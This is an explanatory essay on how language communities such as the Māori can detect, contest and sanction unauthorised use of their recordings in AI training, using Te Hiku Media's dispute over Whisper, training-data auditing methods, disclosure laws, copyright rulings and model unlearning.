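In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that can transcribe dozens of languages and translate them into English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, including about 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. A chart in the paper lists 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 of Hawaiian, or 0.2 and 0.05 per cent of the total, but the paper does not name the websites, broadcasters or speakers the recordings came from.

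Staff at Te Hiku Media came across these figures because they work on speech recognition themselves. They had been excited about fine-tuning Whisper into a bilingual Māori and English model, but then began to wonder how it could already transcribe Māori. By early February 2023 they had published their response, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023) quotes its main questions about where developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result.

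In the longer extracts in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, Mahelona and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had scraped the audio from the web and objected that it might have had no right to use it. They also warned that an authoritarian government could fine-tune a model like Whisper to improve its surveillance of Indigenous groups. In their view, companies that say they are supporting minority languages create more opportunities for outsiders than for the speakers. They argued that only Māori should sell Māori language services, and that the communities the data came from should decide what happens to it.

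The surveillance objection is the hardest for OpenAI to answer, because the company published Whisper's weights. A police force could run the model on its own computers, and neither OpenAI nor Te Hiku Media would know.

Te Hiku Media fine-tuned Whisper on data it holds under its Kaitiakitanga License. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the post, reports that the fine-tuned model made significantly fewer errors, added punctuation and transcribed speech more exactly. The station nevertheless said it would not put such a model into production, for ethical reasons. It gave up the improvement to avoid relying on data of unknown origin, a choice that was easier for an organisation that could build its own speech recogniser.

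Others working on Indigenous languages have chosen to build on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. *Mai Ho‘omāuna i ka ‘Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team that included two researchers from the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo improved Whisper's transcription of Hawaiian. The team trained a separate language model on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text and used it to choose between Whisper's possible transcripts. Hawaiian speakers may get a useful tool sooner this way, but it still depends on the 338 hours of Hawaiian audio in Whisper's training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can trace.

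### The request to remove Māori

Keoni Mahelona also asked about Whisper's training data on Hugging Face, where people download the model. Posting as mahelona in *Source of audio used to train Whisper*, he asked whether the hours of Māori and Hawaiian audio had come from YouTube and was told that only OpenAI knew.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, another user, mmitchell, proposed working with Māori to clarify how others could use their data, and retraining Whisper without Māori-language data and releasing it again. Sanchit Gandhi confirmed that the multilingual versions were trained on about 1,400 hours of Māori speech, scraped from the web like the rest of the data. But Hugging Face had only the finished models, and OpenAI had kept the dataset to itself, so nobody else could retrain them.

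Gandhi instead suggested preventing Whisper from recognizing Māori. Whisper starts each transcript by predicting the language, and a programmer can set the probability of Māori to zero. The software will then treat Māori speech as some other language, probably with nonsensical results. This would stop a well-meaning company from offering Māori transcription by accident, but anyone running the model could leave the setting off, and it wouldn't remove anything the model had learned.

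Mahelona answered that his team wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and was not asking for the data itself. This is a much smaller request than retraining, and OpenAI could meet it without releasing any audio.

OpenAI did not respond when Chandran asked for comment in 2023. That November it released a newer version of Whisper, which still handles Māori, and it does not appear to have named the sources since.

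The figure of 1,381 hours of Māori may be wrong. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each clip, and Radford and colleagues found that most of what it had labelled as Welsh speech with English translations was in English. Some of the Māori could be mislabelled too. The objection doesn't depend on the exact number, since Whisper can transcribe some Māori, but a community that wanted to claim a share of the benefits would need a better count.

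OpenAI also didn't have to publish the chart. Without it, Te Hiku Media would have known that the model could handle Māori but not how much Māori audio OpenAI had used.

### Testing a model for traces of the recordings

If a developer doesn't say what it trained a model on, an outsider can test the model for signs of the community's recordings. In the simplest method, membership inference, a tester plays the model a clip and checks how much probability it gives to the correct transcript. Models usually give higher probabilities to examples they trained on, so an unusually high probability suggests that the clip was in the training data.

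Any model can easily transcribe a slow, clear speaker, so an accurate transcript is weak evidence that the model trained on the clip. A stronger test compares the suspect model with others that the tester has trained, some with the clip and some without it. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried this on language models with up to a billion weights. Given one text the model had trained on and one it hadn't, the test would pick the right one less than 70 per cent of the time in realistic conditions, against 50 per cent for guessing. Speech models may behave differently from text models, but OpenAI trained the original Whisper for only two to three passes over its data, which gives a model little chance to memorise any one clip. Fine-tuning for many passes over 200 hours of speech would probably leave clearer traces.

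Dataset inference looks for a small effect across a whole collection. Suppose a community has 200 hours of recordings and withholds 10 of them, chosen at random, from everyone. It later suspects that a company trained a model on the other 190. If the model gets 20 per cent of words wrong in the released recordings and 26 per cent wrong in the withheld ones, the gap is suspicious, because the speakers, microphones and subjects are much the same in both.

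Pratyush Maini and colleagues used a method of this kind on language models in 2024. It correctly identified which parts of a public text collection a model had trained on, with no false alarms. However, their threshold allowed one false alarm in ten, and a community would want a stricter one before accusing a company in public. The method also fails if the withheld recordings differ from the released ones. If a steward kept back only the elders' oldest tapes, every model would do worse on them, including models that had never trained on the archive.

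Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership inference can't prove that a model was trained on someone's data, because nobody knows how often the test would flag a model that wasn't. Measuring this would require a copy of the same model trained without the data, which only the developer could make. They accept tests in which the data's owner makes a random choice before publishing, because the owner can then calculate the chance of a false alarm.

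In 2025 Saksham Rastogi and colleagues applied this idea to sets of test questions for language models. They wrote several differently worded versions of each question, published one and kept the others secret. A model trained on the published version should assign a slightly higher probability to that version than to the secret ones. The method detected question sets that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001 per cent of it.

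A language archive could adapt this for new recordings. Each speaker would read every sentence twice, and the steward would toss a coin to decide which take to release. A model that has never trained on the archive should do better on the released take about half the time, or about 500 times in 1,000 sentences. If a model did better on the released take 560 times, the chance of a result that high by luck would be less than 1 in 10,000. The steward wouldn't need to put anything false in the archive. It is uncertain whether a speech model trained on the released takes would do better on them often enough for this test to work.

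### Planting a record

Mapmakers used to add fake streets to their maps to catch anyone who copied them. An archive could similarly publish a clip with a transcript that includes an invented word nobody says in the recording. If a company's model produced that word when transcribing the clip, the model was probably trained on the archive's transcript.

Google researchers have used a related trick to test what their own speech recognisers memorise. They recorded random sentences and sped up the recordings until the words were very hard to recognise. A model that transcribed them correctly had almost certainly been trained on their transcripts.

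But planted records are easy to lose in a large body of data. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues hid nonsense passages in the training text of a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Even when they repeated long passages 1,000 times, their test distinguished planted passages from unplanted ones only about 75 per cent of the time. Such repetition would also be caught by steps like those Radford and colleagues took, which included removing many duplicate transcripts and inspecting sources on which an early version of their model made many errors.

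Elders may also dislike false words in a collection their grandchildren will learn from. The steward would have to keep a secret list of the planted records and remove them before training the community's own models.

Developers sometimes leave accidental traces of their training data in a model. When given silence, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper sometimes produces the credit line of a volunteer subtitling group, presumably because so many of its training transcripts ended with one. Early versions also tended to add speakers' names, which were nearly always wrong. OpenAI stopped this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without names, so a developer can remove a clue about its training data without meaning to hide anything.

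All these tests need a model the community can reach, and most of them need more than its finished transcripts.

| Method | What the steward does before releasing recordings | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one clip | Nothing | Its probabilities for a transcript; the stronger test also needs computing power to train other models |
| Dataset inference | Keeps back a random sample | Preferably probabilities; error rates in ordinary transcripts are a weaker substitute |
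| Two takes of each sentence | Chooses at random which take to release | Preferably probabilities, for hundreds of sentences |
| Planted record | Adds the record and keeps a secret list | Ordinary transcripts may be enough |

Anyone can get probabilities from Whisper because its weights are public. A company that offers transcription only through its website normally returns just the text. Tests that use these probabilities are therefore easiest to run on models with public weights, which a community has the least chance of withdrawing from use.

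A negative result from any of these tests proves very little, because a model may have trained on the recordings without memorising enough for the test to detect it. None of the tests can be prepared for recordings that are already public in full, which probably include much of the Māori speech used to train Whisper.

### What disclosure laws require

A community could more easily find out that its rules were broken if developers had to say what they trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

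Under the template, a developer reports the total amount of each type of data only within a very wide range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the amount of text as "More than 10 trillion tokens", a token being a word or part of one. OpenAI describes the content as a "multilingual mixture" that includes public data, data from partners and synthetic data. Suppose all the writing in the invented community's language is 1,000 web pages of 500 words each, and each word takes five tokens. That would come to 2.5 million tokens, or at most 0.000025 per cent of the total.

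Companies must also list the web domains they scraped most heavily, generally the top 10 per cent by amount of content. A national broadcaster might appear on the list, but a village archive could easily fall below the cut-off. If a community's recordings were on YouTube, the list would name YouTube and not the channel. The law may not cover a model like Whisper, because the Commission's guidelines use a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one that isn't general-purpose.

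Many companies have not done even this much. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project, which tracks the summaries, has found them vague, incomplete and hard to locate. In a preliminary count, it found no summary for 46 models.

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to developers of generative AI that people in the state can use. It requires them to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, which seems to be what Mahelona wanted to know, but only in a high-level summary. Under the heading "Sources and Owners of Datasets", Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" and says that some of its own data are synthetic. These are types of data, so owners could not tell from them whether their own recordings were used. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California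 Civil Code Section 3111* is similarly general. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that compares AI companies, scored OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

Neither law would reveal that a company had used recordings of one small language unless they belonged to a dataset large enough for the company to name. Developers can reasonably object to listing everything they scraped, because the list would run to millions of entries and help their competitors. A table of hours or words by language would be much shorter and is feasible, since OpenAI published one for Whisper in 2022. A community could at least use such a table to decide whether to start asking questions.

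### Recording where data came from

Indigenous groups have asked that data carry a record of their origin. Under the Māori data sovereignty principles quoted by the Open University, all data have a *whakapapa*, or genealogy, and records should show where the data came from, why and in what circumstances they were collected, and who was involved. The engineers' association IEEE has developed a recommended practice, IEEE 2890, for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data.

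Like the Traditional Knowledge labels, such records would help an honest developer, but a program that copied only the audio would leave them behind. The community would then need another way to find out about the copying.

Permissions are often unclear even in datasets that researchers share openly. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba assessed 249 African language technology projects on 24 aspects of their copyright, licensing and governance practices. They rated 37 per cent as high risk and most as medium risk, so fewer than one in seven were low risk. Unclear permissions, ambiguous licences and missing legal justification often occurred together.

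The best predictors of how clear the licensing was were who had funded the project and whether it had a commercial aim. Where the authors came from made little difference. Funders could therefore help by requiring a clear licence before paying for a dataset, as many already require an open one.

The ratings mean that a community may have trouble showing misuse, though they don't show that anyone misused the data. If a dataset is listed as "free for research" and its download page has no terms, a company that trained a commercial model on it can say it didn't know of any restriction. The invented community should therefore keep a dated copy of the terms with each release of its recordings, along with a list of everyone who received that release.

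### Listening to other people's models

Checking how a model behaves requires much less access than checking what data it was trained on. Te Hiku Media has built a test called Te Taumata. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, uses it to compare the station's own speech recogniser with Whisper and a model from Meta. Testers need only the transcripts a model produces, so they can test a model even if the company keeps its weights private.

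OpenAI tested Whisper's Māori on FLEURS, a public set of recordings in which people read translated Wikipedia sentences. The best version in 2022 got 38.5 per cent of the Māori words wrong. Duncan and colleagues found only four Māori speakers in FLEURS, two of them with poor pronunciation, and a number of beginners' grammar mistakes. Te Taumata has 37 speakers, and its most important part uses native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku Media's recogniser improved on those speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. A company that relied on the public test could believe its recogniser was improving in Māori when it was getting worse at the speech the community most wants to preserve.

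The station keeps Te Taumata private to protect the community's sovereignty. This also stops developers from training on the answers. But a company can't check the results for itself, although Duncan and colleagues say that others working on Māori speech recognition contact them to collaborate.

Such a test can show that a model handles northern Māori badly or imitates a dead elder, but not who is using the model or why.

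### What the neighbours can see

The farmers on Valencia's canals could see a neighbour's open gate while they waited for their own turn, so they did not need tests to detect a violation. When a company trains a model, members of a language community are not normally near the computers, and they are not waiting for a turn that depends on how much data the company takes.

Te Hiku Media discovered Whisper by chance, while its engineers were reading about speech recognition for their own purposes. Chance discoveries also happen within the station. Leoni and colleagues describe how language specialists were preparing transcripts to test how the recogniser handled changes of speaker when they noticed that it also struggled to write long numbers. A community that only supplies recordings will miss many of the problems its members would notice if they used the model every day, in a school or a radio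 station.

Gated access also lets the steward see how outsiders use the model. If the model runs only on the steward's server, every request passes through that server, and the staff who maintain the service will see the records as part of their work. Suppose a school has approval to caption its lessons and normally sends 20 hours of audio a month. If it sends 600 hours in March, mostly at night, the steward can call the school and ask why. There may be an innocent reason, such as a teacher transcribing an old collection of tapes.

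Regular contact can help a community notice broken rules after it has handed over its recordings. The conditions in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) limited the recordings to agreed uses and forbade financial gain from access to them. They also called for a review of whether the resulting tools had become better at handling dialects and transcribing names no longer in use. Such a review is meant to improve the tools, but it also gives the people who supplied the recordings a chance to see how they were used. The invented community could ask for a review every six months.

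The steward has to decide how closely to monitor requests to the model. Tapped phone calls might be recognisable as thousands of short, poor-quality conversations between two people, but someone would have to listen to them to be sure, and the steward would have to store other people's private speech to make that possible. A community that bans surveillance should be reluctant to record its own users. For most requests, it could keep only the amount of audio, the time and the account name, and ask for an explanation when these look unusual. Some misuse would go unnoticed, particularly by a contractor who sent only a few calls a day.

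The steward also cannot see what happens outside its own server. An approved user can save the transcripts and pass them on, or use them to train another model. A police force that the steward has turned away can download Whisper and fine-tune it on whatever recordings it can find, without appearing in the log.

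## What can a community do to a developer that breaks its rules?

Suppose the steward learns that a developer that signed the invented community's licence has sold the speech model to a police contractor, who uses it to transcribe tapped phone calls. The steward would probably email the developer first, because the developer may not have asked what its customer wanted the model for. If the developer ignores the email, the steward can try something harsher, much as Ostrom's villagers raised their fines for repeat offenders.

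| Sanction | Who can impose it | Cost to the community | Has a language community used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private request | Anyone | A few hours | Yes, when Te Hiku Media's Keoni Mahelona asked where Whisper's Māori audio came from |
| Public criticism | Anyone | Staff time, and legal risk if the accusation is wrong | Yes, Te Hiku Media against OpenAI |
| Loss of access | Whoever holds the recordings or runs the model | Lost fees or help from the developer | Standing Rock banned an organisation from its land, but no steward has reported cutting off a model's user |
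| Takedown notice | The copyright owner | Little, unless the uploader contests it | A language organisation has, against a Lakota teacher |
| Lawsuit | A party to the contract, or the copyright owner | Lawyers' fees, often for years | Yes, Standing Rock, but not under a community data licence |
| Removal of the data or model | The developer, usually because a court or regulator orders it | The cost of getting the order | No reported case |

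### Sanctions without a court

A private request works best on honest mistakes, and NOODL allows for these by giving developers 30 days to correct a breach. A community cannot enforce a request to a developer that never signed anything. Perry and colleagues make this point about CC Signals, a Creative Commons proposal that would let people ask developers to openly release any model trained on their work. The request would bind only developers who choose to honour it.

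Public criticism puts more pressure on a company that has something to lose. Te Hiku Media's criticism of Whisper drew international coverage, yet OpenAI still does not appear to have named the sources of Whisper's training data. A developer that hopes to sell software to the community's schools might respond faster. The steward needs to be fairly sure of its evidence, because a false accusation could lead to a defamation claim and make the next accusation easier to dismiss.

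The steward can cut off access without anyone's agreement, and can do so in stages, from a week's suspension to a closed account. How much this hurts depends on how much the sanctioned party wants to return. One of the disability organisations in *Terms of Care* put some members on probation after a dispute over its support for Black Lives Matter, and stopped selling one company's products. Five years later, some of those members were only beginning to return. A developer that already has a copy of the weights has much less reason to seek renewed access.

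The Havasupai and Standing Rock tribes both barred outsiders from their land. The bans could stop new samples or recordings, but each tribe still had to go to court over the material outsiders already held.

A takedown notice is a copyright owner's demand that a website remove something a user has uploaded. The owner doesn't need a lawyer to send one. Under American law, a site that removes the material promptly can avoid liability for it. If the uploader objects, the site normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued. The Lakota Language Consortium's complaint to Memrise worked this way. This power belongs to the copyright owner, who may not be the community.

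Takedown notices work better against copied recordings than against models. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got one website to take down Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but developers had already trained models on it and other copies remained online. To use a notice against a model, the steward would have to argue that the model's weights are a copy of the recordings, and courts disagree about whether they are. A notice would not help against the police contractor, because its phone tapping copies nothing from the archive.

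### What a contract covers and what copyright covers

The community can sue the developer for breach of contract because the developer signed the licence. The contractor made no promise to the community, so the community probably has no contract claim against it. The licence could have extended the ban to buyers by requiring the developer to include it in every sale and let the steward enforce it. A stranger who finds leaked recordings on a file-sharing site is not bound by the contract either.

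Copyright binds even developers who never agreed to a community's rules, but a language community may not own the copyright. The person or university that made a recording often owns the rights in it, while an elder recorded telling a story may own the rights in the story. A steward needs written transfers from both before it can sue with confidence.

Copyright also protects a particular story or recording, but not the facts, vocabulary or grammar that a listener can learn from it. In 2006 Mapuche leaders in Chile tried to take Microsoft to court for translating Windows into their language without their elders' permission, which they said violated their collective heritage. That claim may have moral force, but ordinary copyright does not give a people ownership of its words.

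Copyright may not protect a voice either. American copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds themselves, and the statute expressly allows new recordings that imitate them. An AI imitation of an elder's voice telling a new story could therefore fall outside the copyright in recordings of that elder. Some laws protect voices separately. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers AI imitations, including some made after the person's death, but it gives the right to the individual and then the heirs, not to the community as a group.

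A licence can draw on both contract and copyright law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the creator of free model-railway software could sue for copyright infringement when a company ignored licence conditions such as giving credit. Another court limited this approach in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), holding that breaking a condition is infringement only if the breach involves something copyright controls, such as copying. A community could therefore probably use copyright to enforce "Credit the archive whenever you copy a recording", but it would probably have to enforce "No surveillance" as a contract.

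### Has anyone sued under a community licence?

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reported lawsuits under community data licences such as Te Hiku Media's, NOODL or Esethu. Tarkowski asks what recourse communities would have if a company violated NOODL, but does not answer the question. He adds that NOODL's creators expect to enforce it partly through outreach.

Standing Rock's suit against the Lakota Language Consortium is the closest case, but it relies on agreements with speakers and a tribal code. The consortium's defence cites broad release forms and the age of the claims, which suggests that a steward should use narrower forms and keep track of the deadline for suing.

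A lawsuit can take a long time, even for a well-funded plaintiff. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued the AI music company Suno on 21 January 2025 and got its first judgment 18 months later, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Small-claims procedures are faster and cheaper where they exist. The US Copyright Claims Board charges $100 to bring a case and can award up to $30,000, but the other side can opt out, and the board does not hear contract disputes.

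### The case for lawful training

Developers argue that training takes nothing that copyright protects. A child who learns a language from her grandmother's stories, they say, owes no one a royalty for the grammar. A model trained on 200 hours of speech likewise learns facts, such as how the language's vowels sound, and copyright was never meant to let anyone own facts. On this view, the law should apply if the model repeats a story, but not to the training itself.

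Developers also say it would be impossible to get permission for every recording used to train a model like Whisper, whose training audio came from all over the internet. If the law required a licence for each recording, the largest companies might pay only for the most profitable languages, leaving speakers of small languages with worse tools.

These are good arguments for a model that transcribes speech. They are much weaker for one that imitates a particular elder, because such a model copies what was personal about her recordings. They also don't excuse a developer that bypassed a password or broke a contract. Courts have tended to make a similar distinction, giving developers considerable freedom to train while looking closely at how they got the material and whether the model repeats it.

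### Bartz v. Anthropic

In the United States, three authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. He ruled that fair use also covered scanning books Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a permanent library of pirated ones.

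Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete any models, and it ended the authors' case before an appeals court could rule on training.

For a speech archive, how the developer obtained the recordings could matter more than what it did with them. On this reasoning, an archive would have a weak claim if it posted everything for free download, but it could have a much better one if it kept its recordings behind a login and someone took them without permission. Registration matters too, because the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. An archive that registers its recordings early can claim fixed damages in the United States without proving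 its financial losses.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in a case against Meta. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta still won because the authors who sued it had not produced evidence of such harm.

### The GEMA cases

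German courts have been tougher on models that reproduce their training data. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine songs, which users could extract, and that storing them this way was copying. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose its use of the lyrics and the related revenue, and pay damages. Each breach of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

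The same court ruled against Suno in July 2026. Suno had downloaded songs from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier. GEMA prompted Suno's music generator with each song's title, lyrics and a style, but no melody, and entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times. The results were recognisably similar to the originals.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Suno argued that its weights held learned patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the similarity. The court disagreed because the prompts had not specified a tune. European law lets people copy works to analyse them, under an exception for text and data mining. The court applied this exception to preparing the training material but not to songs that stayed in the finished model. It also held that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, which alone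 would have ruled out the exception. The judgment is not final, and the 176 attempts will probably come up on appeal.

The community could use the Suno reasoning if a model recited a long passage from an elder's story, but it would be much harder to use against a model that had only become better at transcribing the language. The ruling on access might help a family whose elder's stories are on YouTube, if they could show that the developer had taken the stories from there.

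GEMA also limited its case to six works so that it would have less to prove, according to Complete Music Update. An archive could likewise base its case on six well-documented stories instead of arguing about all 200 hours.

One part of GEMA's success would be hard to repeat. According to PPC Land, the judgment ordered Suno to stop offering the model in Germany and to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States. But the law firm Reed Smith notes that only collecting societies can use the German legal route that let the court rule on Suno's conduct there. A language archive would have to join or form such a society, or limit its claim to what happens in Germany.

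### A more lenient view from Luxembourg

The Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini, in the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the opinion that its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave on 3 November 2026. He thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works.

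*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) accepts that training involves copying but finds no unreasonable harm to the owners of the copied material. However, *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Under the EU rules, owners can also opt out of commercial data mining, but for online material they must do so in a form that software can read.

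The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such opinions. If they follow this one, developers could be allowed to train on the public recordings of a European archive that has said nothing about mining. Adding a machine-readable notice takes little effort, so the steward should do it now.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In London, the photo agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim, about training, during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the country.

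The High Court rejected this in November 2025. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, explains that the judge accepted that such a copy could be intangible, like software, but found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's pictures and that exposing its weights to them in training was not enough. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. There appears to be no ruling yet.

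The London and Munich decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court found songs inside the model and the London court found no pictures. Under the London decision, though, a developer could train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, and a British archive might have no copyright claim unless it could show that the model contained its recordings. A contract that specifies where the developer may train, and which country's courts will hear disputes, would avoid much of this problem.

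### Taking the recordings out of a model

A court can order a developer to stop using a community's recordings, but someone must still decide what to do with the model trained on them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the Munich court recognised that training data are hard to remove from a model and left the developer to find a solution, perhaps by adding filters or retraining.

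In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. A community might ask the commission for a similar order if a developer had deceived its speakers. But the commission chooses its own cases, and no language community is known to have obtained such an order.

Retraining without the disputed recordings is the surest remedy. It may be fairly cheap for the invented community's model, because the developer can fine-tune the original base model again on the remaining data. It would be far more expensive for Whisper, because OpenAI would have to repeat the initial training and any later work.

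A developer can prepare for withdrawals by dividing the data among several models and combining their answers, as Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. If ten models each learned from 20 of the 200 hours, removing one family's recordings could mean retraining only one model. But each model would learn from less speech, which could make all of them worse.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining a model without certain data. The developer adjusts the trained weights to make the model act as if it had never seen the data. One simple method runs training in reverse, making the correct answers less likely. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested such methods by inventing 200 authors and training language models on 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They then tried to make the models forget some of the authors, but none of the standard methods worked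 well.

Compressing a model can also undo some of the forgetting by accident. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models after unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models to four bits per weight, which people often do to run them on cheaper computers, the figure rose to 83 per cent. A model that passes the steward's test on the developer's server could therefore fail it after being compressed to run on a phone.

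Work on voices has been more encouraging. In 2025 Taesoo Kim and colleagues trained a speech generator to stop copying chosen speakers. Given a clip of one of those speakers, it produced speech in varying other voices, and it still copied everyone else well. This is close to what the community wants for its dead elders. But someone with the weights might be able to retrain the model to copy those voices, so the method is safer when the model runs on a server the steward controls.

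### FlexOlmo's removable parts

FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, avoids some of these problems by keeping each owner's contribution separate from the start. It is made of several "experts", parts of the network that each learn from different data.

Everyone starts with the same model, trained on public text. A data owner copies part of it and trains the copy on private data. The original part stays fixed alongside it during training, so the copy learns to work with it. The owner then sends back the trained copy, called an expert, but not the data. A router sets how much each expert is used for each piece of text. To withdraw, the owner has the expert and its router entry deleted, which requires no retraining.

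The researchers tried this with seven collections standing in for private data, including news, computer code and creative writing. The combined model had up to 37 billion weights. Across 31 tests, it did 41 per cent better on average than the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at news, but its performance on everything else mostly stayed the same.

A community could keep its speech in one expert and its ceremonial material out of the system. But FlexOlmo handles text, so someone would have to show that the design works for speech. Deleting the community's expert would also not remove what the public model had already learned from the data another way, such as from a pirated copy of the archive. And the organisation running the combined model has to carry out the deletion.

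None of these methods affects copies of weights that a developer has already released. Suppose 3,000 people have downloaded the speech model before an elder's family objects. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but the old one will keep working on any computer that has it. A court could order particular people to delete their copies, if the steward knew who they were.

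### What disability organisations expect of licences

The November 2026 study *Terms of Care* indicates how far communities trust licences to hold developers to their rules. It involved three organisations representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments, each preparing 400 photographs to improve how AI systems depict its members. After a 90-minute class on copyright, each project leader worked through a plain-language form with a researcher and produced a licence in about an hour.

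The licences reflected each organisation's experiences. A Kenyan organisation banned alterations to its pictures because it had seen images of disabled people turned into jokes online. An organisation for people with dwarfism banned any use by drug companies because its members did not want their pictures to help sell treatments meant to change them. It also banned uses in entertainment, such as wrestling and circus acts. A standard licence would probably have missed these concerns, so the exercise made licences more useful to people without legal training.

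The leaders were much less sure that anyone would obey the terms. The Kenyan leader asked whether they were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face would do the checking. Another leader was somewhat reassured by the idea that Hugging Face's users already knew about licences. *Terms of Care* recommends that platforms help by keeping access records, handling takedown requests and working with bodies that can enforce the terms.

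The licences also have a legal weakness. All three organisations started from a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to alter the work and use it commercially. The Kenyan organisation then banned alterations, and the one for people with dwarfism banned use by for-profit companies. A company could point to the standard licence and argue that it already had permission. A lawyer could fix this by writing a separate licence that doesn't carry the Creative Commons name. The study ended before anyone had used the pictures, so it can't show whether the bans would deter people.

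### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a developer would gain $200,000 by breaking the rules. There is a 5 per cent chance that the steward finds out, and then a 30 per cent chance that a claim succeeds. The developer therefore faces a 1.5 per cent chance of paying. For a developer that cares only about money, the penalty has to satisfy

0.05 × 0.30 × penalty > $200,000

which means that it must be more than about $13.3 million.

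Few communities could hope for that. If the archive held 400 registered stories and got $3,000 for each, as in the Anthropic settlement, it would receive $1.2 million. Multiplying that by 1.5 per cent gives the developer an expected cost of $18,000, less than a tenth of what it gained. The €250,000 fines in Munich add little to this, because they apply only if a company loses and then disobeys the court's order.

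The steward can't rely on a $13.3 million penalty in the contract either, because English and American courts refuse to enforce penalties that are far out of proportion to the interest they protect. A small start-up would also go bankrupt long before it paid that much, so raising the penalty above the value of the start-up's assets would deter it little more.

The steward has to be willing to sue as well. If a case would cost $300,000 and had a 30 per cent chance of success, the claim would have to be worth at least $1 million to cover the cost on average. A developer that knew this might ignore a smaller claim, unless a lawyer had agreed to work for free.

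Better detection helps much more. If the model ran on the steward's server and the chance of discovering a breach rose to 50 per cent, the necessary penalty would fall to about $1.3 million. If the developer also needed continued access worth $250,000, which the steward could cut off without going to court, the same chance of discovery would create an expected loss of $125,000. A court penalty would then need to add only $75,000 in expected losses, so a penalty of $500,000 would be enough.

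These percentages are invented, and many developers would keep a promise even if they could get away with breaking it. But the calculation is a practical reason for the hypothetical community to spend its first $10,000 on running its own server and keeping good records, and to sue only when it can prove a breach.

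## Where does community control fail as models and communities multiply?

A server and good records protect a community only if the developer wants something the steward holds. The more data a developer already has, the less it needs any one community's recordings. And as more communities set their own terms, even a well-meaning developer will struggle to deal with them all.

### One language's share of the data

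The 1,381 hours of Māori audio in the training data for OpenAI's Whisper were 0.2 per cent of the total. If Māori speakers had been able to withhold all of it, Whisper's English would probably have been just as good. Researchers call this tactic a data strike. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists it alongside another tactic, in which people coordinate changes to the data they supply.

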